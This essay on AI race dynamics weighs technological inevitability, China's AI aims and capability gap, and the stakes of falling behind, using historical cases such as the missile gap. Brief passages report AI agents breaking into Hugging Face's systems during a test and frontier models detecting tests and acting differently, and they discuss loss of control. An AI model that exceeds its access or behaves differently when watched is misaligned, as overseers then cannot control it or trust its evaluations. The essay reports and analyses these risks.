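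People who think an outcome is certain may still work for it because they want it sooner. The founders of Mechanize, for example, say openly that they want to hasten full automation. One of Drago's arguments fails for this reason. He says that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to work for it, and that Marx and Calvin, who both campaigned hard, behaved as if they were wrong.

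### One builder or all of them

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the essay soon after it came out. He accepts that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent at present, but argues that it's a mistake to assume it never will be. Over history people have learned to act together in larger groups, and a civilisation that could decide as a whole could also choose which technologies to develop.

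His objection points to a gap in the evidence. Every example in the essay comes from a world of separate inventors, firms and states, each of which had to consider what the others might do. These examples show what happens without coordination, so they can't show that coordination would make no difference.

Kulveit's argument is weakest on timing. The trend he describes is slow at best, and if governments need a century to learn to act together, that will not help with a technology due in ten years. He has therefore shown only that, in principle, the future isn't fixed. A more practical question is whether the few companies and governments that matter for AI could coordinate soon enough. That is also a smaller question, because such coordination doesn't require all of humanity to become a single agent.

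### Determinists and constructivists

Scholars had argued about these questions for decades before anyone applied them to AI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a version of it in 1967. He thought that productive technology follows a definite sequence. His evidence included simultaneous invention, the rarity of advances far ahead of their time, and experts' ability to often foresee the next steps.

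But Heilbroner said the sequence holds only for societies that are interested in creating and using such technology, a condition that Mechanize leaves out. In antiquity, Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine, but well over a thousand years passed before anyone ran a mill with one. Heilbroner also thought that determinism fitted a particular period of history, when markets had set technical change free but the institutions to guide it were still primitive. On that account, determinism could become less true as those institutions improve, which is close to what Kulveit says.

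Langdon Winner, a political theorist, took up the idea of "autonomous technology" in a 1977 book. He wanted to explain how technology can seem out of control when people make every part of it. One answer is that people come to depend on large technical systems and then adjust their goals to suit them. Another is that each invention has effects nobody intended, so society drifts. Drift gives little support to the inevitability premise, though, because a drifting society could have ended up in many different places.

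In the 1980s a new generation of historians and sociologists rejected determinism. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who founded the approach known as the social construction of technology, studied the bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and risky, while many women and older riders saw a dangerous machine they couldn't use. The two groups saw different faults in it, and inventors worked on different remedies. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't care about, and it won them over only when it turned out to be faster. People at the time disagreed even about what problem a bicycle should solve, though the modern design looks obvious in hindsight.

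The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two camps. *Technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post, draws on his history of electric power between 1880 and 1930. The same scientific discoveries could have led to several different machines, and national politics and institutions produced substantially different power systems. Hughes also described what he called technological momentum. A young system is open to influence, but as it grows, more equipment, trained staff, investors and laws depend on it and its direction becomes harder to change, so determinism can seem to fit old systems but not new ones.

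### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks the two camps reach opposite answers because they study different scales, and that each can be right about its own. He works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, but he developed his theory earlier, as an academic. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that scholars who study events close up, through diaries, meetings and design disputes, nearly always find people making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that seem not to depend on what anyone wanted. He compared this to the sea, where a scientist who studies wind and ripples would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water rises and falls with the moon.

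The long trends in technology still need a causal explanation. Dafoe's is military-economic adaptationism, which works in steps.

1. A new technology appears, and every society is free to ignore it.
2. One society adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war.
3. That society can now take trade, land or allies from the others, who have to copy it or lose ground.
4. Leaders learn to see this coming, so they adopt useful technologies before anyone attacks them.
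5. After enough rounds, the societies that remain are the ones that adopted whatever gave them power, even if most people in them would have preferred a world without it.

The final result can come about without anyone choosing it. Historians have an old saying that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition forces people through.

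Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunmakers under central control and, by his account, paid them not to make guns until the country had forgotten how. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan began to copy Western industry as fast as it could. Dafoe overstates the forgetting, since villagers went on using guns to protect their crops from animals. But he is right that Japan could neglect modern weapons for about two centuries because the sea protected it and no stronger power had challenged it, and that it lost this freedom when one did.

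His example from British history is less convincing. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War made the cost unbearable and the country adopted a national grid. But Parliament had ordered a national grid in 1926, so the war can't have driven that decision, though cost may well have.

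The mechanism is strongest when the advantage is large and comes quickly, when rivals are close enough to exploit a weakness, and when a society can see what it is missing. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how hard they compete and therefore how willing their leaders are to speed up adoption. If they are right, the pressure on a country should ease when the world becomes less threatening. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still motivates governments.

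Competitive pressure to adopt a technology is weak when the benefit is small or slow, or when distance or alliances protect those who go without it. It also weakens when someone can make a rule that binds all the competitors. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river puts pressure on its competitors to do the same, until a law forbids them all from doing it. States have no such lawmaker above them, so the pressure lasts longer, but it does not rule out an agreement between them.

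Applied to AI, the theory fits some parts of the inevitability premise better than others, because it explains how a technology spreads once somebody has it. Milner and Solstad note that states get most of their technology from abroad, so most countries usually adopt technologies and rarely invent them. Unsurprisingly, governments that see a rival gain from AI will want it too. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so rivals have no winner to copy and can respond only to forecasts of what it would do. Forecasts can influence people as strongly as facts, but people can argue about them and change their minds.

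The theory also predicts that competition rewards what makes a society stronger, but a system that escapes its makers' control would not make them stronger for long. Dafoe allowed for something like this in his early work, where he placed the natural environment above military and economic competition, because a society can beat all its neighbours and then ruin the land it lives on. Competition can still push people into such a mistake if the technology gives them an advantage at first and the damage comes later.

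### A reactor that came to look inevitable

Most nuclear power stations today use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water* says that light water was not an obvious choice, and that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) traces the success of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early for its submarines and developed it heavily. Light water therefore had a large head start when a market for power stations emerged, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Know-how passed from the armed forces to civilian agencies and then to private industry, a pattern that Di Nucci (2019) describes in the early nuclear industry more generally.

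The theory behind this concerns technologies with increasing returns, which get better or cheaper the more people use them. Suppose that the first reactor of design A costs 100, the first of design B costs 90, and each reactor built makes the next one of the same design cheaper by 5. B is always cheaper than A after the same number of reactors. But if a navy has already paid for five reactors of design A, the sixth costs 75, and a power company that wants the cheapest reactor will buy it. That purchase lowers the price of A to 70, while B still costs 90. Every buyer makes a sensible decision, but B never gets the orders that would have made it cheaper than A.

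Britain and France spent fifteen years trying to make a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core the basis of the world's nuclear power. The last such plant was sold in 1967, to Spain, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, light water reactors dominated the market completely, and only a Canadian design that used heavy water remained a possible competitor. An observer that year could easily have concluded that the other designs could never have succeeded.

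How much the early choice mattered is open to dispute. Cowan reports that light water was considered inferior to its competitors, but nobody can test what would have happened with a different submarine programme. Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate such stories, and that the path taken was usually the most practical one anyway. But in this case two governments backed the gas-cooled design and it had a real chance of leading, so it is hard to believe that only one outcome was possible.

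The case also shows that early choices and selection by competition can work together. The Navy wanted nuclear submarines because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so competition largely explains why somebody built compact reactors in the 1950s. It is a much weaker explanation for why power stations on land, where space hardly matters, ended up with the same design.

### What convergence leaves open

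The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most careful version of the long-run claim. He proposes that if scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He doesn't specify which machines will provide capabilities such as cheap flight or very powerful computing, or when. If researchers neglect one route to a capability, he expects general progress to eventually make some route so easy that even a small effort will be enough.

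Bostrom knew that the conjecture might be false. Some capability might always be too difficult to develop, or people might never develop it even though the rest of science carried on. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would have to be an example of the second case, so its supporters have to reject the conjecture, but someone who wants a delay of ten or twenty years can accept it.

Even the founders of Mechanize leave the date of automation partly to human choice. They grant that delay may be possible, and describe the real decision as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do so. Dafoe thinks a breakthrough in AI can't come before computing is cheap enough, and is unlikely to come long afterwards, because by then any doctoral student can afford to try. But the price of computing depends on how much people invest in chips, so their investment can also change when a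 breakthrough is likely.

The tech tree fixes the order of two inventions only where one needs the other. In computer security, which is Drago's example, nothing requires people to develop the means of attack before the means of defence, and whoever pays for the research can affect which comes first. Choices can also affect the form a technology takes. Most of the reactors running seventy years after the Navy's choice are descended from a submarine reactor, though that choice didn't decide whether the world would have nuclear power.

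## Is the rival racing?

The case for full speed depends on a particular competitor, which for American politicians is China. The rival premise is that China is racing and that it will not stop. These are separate claims, since a country that is racing could still accept a limit later, and one that is in no hurry could still refuse every limit.

### Superintelligence, products and weapons

People use "the AI race" to mean several different contests. One is a race to superintelligence, whose winner might dominate everyone else. Companies also compete to sell AI products and the chips that run them, which is ordinary commerce on a very large scale. Armed forces compete to use AI in drones, targeting and cyberattacks. China could compete hard in any one of these and stay out of the others.

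China's commercial and military use of AI doesn't show that anyone in Beijing is trying to build a superintelligence. A Chinese company that sells a cheap model around the world wants customers. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligentised" warfare, and Chinese generals are almost certainly working on it, as American generals are, but an army doesn't need AGI to improve its drones with image recognition.

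An article in Lawfare objects that a race implies a finish line and that AI competition has none. Armies keep accumulating dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint, and according to the article, the case for racing is even weaker in the economy. The one possible exception is the race to superintelligence, which has something like a finish line only if a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

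American officials have sometimes assumed, on little evidence, that China is racing to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* records that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

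### What the Chinese government has planned

Beijing's main AI plan is about using the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan, "AI Plus", in August 2025. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). The emphasis had not changed a year later. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) described officials focused on domestic uses of AI that they could monitor and steer. In October 2026 the State Council repeated that practical applications should drive innovation, according to the Italian site L'Antidiplomatico's *La scommessa di Pechino sull'"AI Plus"* (2026).

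Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, relies heavily on this difference in aims. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. But Amadori and colleagues also quote him as saying that AI might plausibly reach a point where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

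The way China treats its best models supports him. Rendall and colleagues point out that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with suitable hardware, including Americans, can download and run them. A government that expected the best model to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to allow this. But a company that is behind can publish its models to win users, and might stop once it had something nobody else had.

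China has also proposed ways to govern AI internationally. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation. A year later President Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control, according to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (Mint, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report. The country's internet regulator had already warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. jacquesthibs (2026) adds in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article didn't call for slowing down and that some people read it as the journal's own view.

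These statements show that Chinese officials know about the danger. They are weaker evidence about what officials will do, because a government can fear superintelligence and still want to be the one that builds it, as many Americans do.

China's plan for wide adoption of AI doesn't rule out a second plan for AGI. The Wire China, which published Ó hÉigeartaigh's article, also ran the opposite view, that Beijing's focus on deployment doesn't mean it isn't serious about AGI. Official documents have become less ambiguous. In 2017 the Chinese term for AGI could mean AI with many uses. The new Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

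Some of this interest dates back to at least 2017, when a national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, followed up that plan by examining some 30 organisations that work on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and links between brains and computers. It concluded that China regards this research as a path to general AI. But a state that funds many lines of research over decades is preparing for a technology, which is different from racing to build it.

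Chinese policy also changes. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that leaders have moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong they thought China's technology and economy were. Evidence from 2025 that China is not racing may therefore be out of date by 2027.

### What Chinese companies want

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk much more like their American counterparts. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was now the company's primary objective. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.AI), told his staff that for the next two years the company would put AGI ahead of quick commercial returns. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. A day earlier Yan Junjie, who runs MiniMax,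 had promised to take no pay until AGI arrived.

Tang's plan includes self-improving systems that can rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that human engineers no longer limit the pace (Ke Yang, 2026, *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布*). Tang also promised billions of yuan for research into how models reach their decisions. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese scientists generally don't imagine self-improvement as Silicon Valley does, as a rapid loop of AI building AI, but Tang's proposal is at least close to that loop.

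Ke Yang noted that both letters came as early investors in the two companies were becoming free to sell their shares. That gave Tang and Yan good reason to sound ambitious, so the letters are better evidence of what investors like to hear than of how close either company is. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If he is right, they are trying to build a very useful product and don't expect the winner to rule the world.

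Chinese AI companies have a lot of money behind them. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (2026). The seven largest American technology companies are spending an average of $100 billion each this year. ByteDance needs data centres to serve its users whether or not it ever attempts a superintelligence, because the amount of text its Doubao models handle each day nearly tripled in the first half of 2026.

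Chinese companies do best as fast followers. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that once somebody has proved a method, Chinese teams can usually work it out within months. He thought China lacked people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas. Another speaker, Lin Junyang of Alibaba, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. ChinaTalk published a translation of the discussion as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

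One way to follow quickly is distillation, which means training a model on the output of another. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in April 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had very probably done this with American models, and American companies have made similar accusations since. If the accusations are true, they show that Chinese companies badly want to keep up. But a company that learns from a rival's answers usually ends up close behind that rival.

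The evidence currently favors the claim that China "will not stop". Mint reports that Beijing defended its pace during the American quarrel of September 2026, and that some Chinese engineers saw extinction as a distant worry while they were still trying to catch up. But the American proposal that Chinese officials rejected came with tighter chip controls on China. They might respond differently to an equal limit on both countries.

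### How far behind is China?

The best-known measure of the gap is in Stanford's AI Index, and Qi gave it as 2.7 percent for 2026. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, which can't be right if both figures come from the same measure.

In its 2025 edition, Stanford took the figure from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score that works like a chess rating. If the best models score about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. The standard formula turns a lead of 40 points into an expected share of the votes:

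1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

So people would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. The percentage gap between the scores means little, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If the website added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though no votes had changed.

Estimates in months are easier to interpret. They measure how long it took a Chinese model to match a score that an American model had already reached. The research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one index, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at six to seven months.

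Both kinds of figure can be accurate. Most people ask everyday questions that several models answer well, so their votes barely reflect a lead on the hardest tasks, which are the tasks that matter for the worry about superintelligence.

Individual tests can favour either side. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models assessed by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is more powerful than Opus 4.8, on one test of finding security flaws. A company can tune a model for a well-known test, so one win doesn't show that the model is better overall. American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so comparisons of released models may understate their lead.

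Qian argues that people still fear China despite such measurements because they count other supposed advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity doesn't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Qian thinks people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

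China may not lead even in AI adoption, where it has chosen to compete. A Foreign Affairs article, summarised in Russian by Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, argues that the United States is ahead because its companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese companies do. Some small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's models had no computer systems to collect the data.

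### What Washington's chip sales imply

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 was far better than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell to China, though it was not Nvidia's newest. Rendall and colleagues take this and other loosening of the controls as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

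A government that thought a lead of a few months would decide the world's future would hardly sell its rival chips, the thing the rival most lacked. Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia will be slower to switch to Chinese chips. That reasoning suits a government trying to keep a market better than one trying to win a race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in The Wire China that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI and cared more about the worldwide dominance of American technology.

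By allowing the sales, the administration made it harder for itself to argue that the delay from safety rules is unacceptable because every month counts. But the sales don't prove that nobody in Washington believes in the race. Many members of Congress opposed them, and a government can act against its own beliefs when a large company wants to sell something.

Beijing has been just as inconsistent. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers. Officials who thought a decisive contest was months away would have wanted every chip they could get.

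### How a false belief can start a race

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if each only wants to be safe. Neither government can be sure what the other intends, so it has to judge by what the other builds, and weapons meant for defence often look the same as weapons meant for attack. Each arms as a precaution, which the other takes as a threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

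AI makes the dilemma worse in some ways. The same data centre can train a model to read X-rays or to break into computer networks. Rendall and colleagues add that officials can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that the available tests are imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead.

Suppose that China has no plan to build a superintelligence, but American officials are convinced that it does. The United States speeds up its own AI development and cuts off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials now see a rival trying to gain a decisive lead and hold them back, so the prudent response is to start their own programme. American analysts find the programme and conclude that they were right all along, but China started it only because the United States acted on a false belief.

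Some events of 2026 fit this pattern. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed its companies to match it. Zhipu said in August that it had, Mint reports. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to impose technology controls and monopolise standards, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. Chen is worried about how the United States is already using its lead, while American officials worry about what China would do if it were ahead.

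China's 2017 plan came before most American talk of a race, so that talk can't have created all of China's ambition. Chinese companies also want the profits that AI could bring. The security dilemma better explains why both countries might speed up than why either started.

The dilemma also assumes that both sides would rather be safe than dominant. If a rival wants to dominate, holding back won't reassure it and may help it win. A government therefore has to find out which kind of rival it faces, and governments have seriously misjudged this before.

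### The bomb Germany wasn't building

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany also had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, so it was reasonable to fear a German bomb.

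By early 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to be used in the war. That June, Heisenberg and his colleagues asked Albert Speer, the armaments minister, for so little money that Speer concluded the work would not affect the outcome. The US Army took charge of the American project the same summer. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The German programme cost roughly a thousandth as much and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

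In November 1944, an Allied scientific intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that proved how little Germany had done toward a bomb. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of the year because he saw no further reason to build the bomb. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, and then dropped two on Japan, which had no prospect of building its own.

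The Allies' early fear of a German bomb was sensible given what they knew, and in 1942 nobody could safely have assumed that Germany would fail to build one. The mistake came later, when the project continued after the reason for starting it had gone. By then it had its own staff, factories and budget, and a new use in the war against Japan.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and Americans realised that a rocket able to reach orbit could also reach the United States. In 1958 US intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had about four missiles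 ready to fire, and the United States had several times as many.

The analysts had based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories could produce rather than what they were producing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. Analysts could easily make similar mistakes about AI, such as treating a national target as an accomplishment or a founder's letter as a progress report.

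Kennedy's government learned early on that the United States was ahead in missiles, but it still built up to about 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union then built the large force that Americans had wrongly feared in 1958, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up was one cause, and the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also persuaded Moscow that it needed more missiles.

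The suspicion that a rival is racing is sometimes correct. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. A government can therefore err as badly by assuming that every rival is harmless as by assuming that every rival is racing.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress, and recommends that any American government project spend heavily on finding out how much progress China is really making. Its suggestions include tracking how much power Chinese data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in, and which researchers matter most. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because missiles need launch sites. They can also photograph large data centres, but the images can't show what is being trained inside.

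## What would falling behind cost?

Even if American officials knew exactly how far China had got, they would still have to decide how much coming second would harm the United States. The stakes premise is a comparison of two dangers, a rival's victory and the race itself, but politicians who rely on it usually describe only the first.

### The case for fearing second place

The premise took its current form in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make about ten years of progress in one. The first country to reach that point, he argued, could then use the same automated researchers to develop weapons. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far better technology routed the Iraqi army in a ground war of about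 a hundred hours. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

The lead might also be permanent. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who contrasts the AI race with the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more. But a better AI also helps build its successor, so Brose thinks a country that falls behind may never catch up. AI already does some of this work. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

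In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He gave two reasons. Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, which American companies were "carefully preventing", and if they avoided that, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason is hard to accept after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

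The moral version of the premise rests on the fear of lasting authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four technologies that Amodei thinks autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI-powered mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist that he calls a "virtual Bismarck". A government with all four might never fall to a revolt or a coup. If it also dominated every other country, no foreign army could remove it either. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* names the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI this way.

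If a loss would last forever, even a small chance of it could justify taking large risks to avoid it. But this argument holds only if better models make a country more powerful, the extra power amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, and the winner keeps control of its AI.

### From a better model to a stronger country

Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep up with China, but he calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain". Turning a high test score into drones on a battlefield requires finding the minerals, building the factories, training the engineers and delivering the finished weapons. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean, how large the gap is, and whether it would outlast the next model release.

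History gives some support to this doubt. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and thought a country was unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, armies need large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics is too slow to supply them soon. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, similarly argues that the economic gains go to the country that spreads AI through its industries rather than the first to build a frontier model.

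Slow diffusion makes a Chinese lead in models less frightening, but China could still be a threat. The Cipher Brief reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. If China and the United States had equally good models, China might be able to make more drones with them. An American government worried about that should build more factories, which it can do without training models any faster.

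Cyberattacks fit the argument for racing better, because a model that finds security flaws can be useful on the day it is finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even wars between countries with strong cyber forces have seen few very damaging cyberattacks. But the research they cite dates from 2022, before AI systems could find serious flaws on their own, so it is a poor guide to what a large lead could do now.

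### From a stronger country to a dominant one

If AI progress is continuous, the winner of the race needs a wide lead, so being first may not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this by imagining AI systems numbered by capability. A country with a level 30 system might easily defeat one whose best system was at level 15, but gain little advantage over one at level 29.

Leads in AI have so far been narrow. The American lead is still a matter of months, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. Brose expects better AI to make a lead grow, but if it already did, the gap should have widened. He could reply that the effect will begin only when AI does nearly all of the research. That may be right, but it is a forecast that experience so far does not support.

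A country that falls behind can also steal the leader's models. Security researchers rate AI companies on a five-level scale, and a company at the top level could keep out a determined, well-funded state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the leading companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that no quick fix would get them to level four or five. Stealing a model could close the gap in quality, but the country would still need chips to run it. If the United States has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies of the same AI.

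Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. To remove another country's deterrent, an AI would have to find its submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. Either would have to work almost perfectly. If an attacker had a 98% chance of destroying or intercepting each of 300 warheads, an average of six would get through. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States would not risk losing even one major city in a war with China.

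According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Other sceptics stress that a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't help the case for racing, because if nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do, nobody can count on it to obey the country that built it.

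### Keeping control of the winning system

An intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to gain a wide lead, but it is also when people are most likely to lose control, because each new system would arrive before anyone had properly studied the last. An advance fast enough to make domination possible is therefore less likely to leave a government in charge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that even if an intelligence explosion is likely, it may not give any country a decisive advantage.

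People could lose control of an AI even if it isn't hostile. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can often detect tests and sometimes act differently as a result. How likely this is to end in disaster remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence whose author found it hard to be very confident either that the danger is large or that it doesn't exist.

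Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. The passage Bauschard quotes doesn't support this, because Amodei mentions the risk of losing control first and discusses military domination as what would follow if China kept control of its AI. A fairer criticism is that Amodei doesn't say how likely either outcome is.

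In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If American leaders think Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction, they will accept the 10% risk and build it.

That result depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. If it builds, there is a 10% chance of extinction. Let extinction be *k* times as bad as domination. Building is then the worse choice if

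10*k* > 2*k* + 18

which is true when *k* is greater than 2.25. On these invented figures, someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as Chinese rule should hold back. The 20% is open to question too. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States paces itself misread what Beijing can do.

People have disagreed about such choices before. Some Americans in the Cold War said "better dead than red". But when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

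### Why a decisive prize makes a race dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing from the racers' own assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

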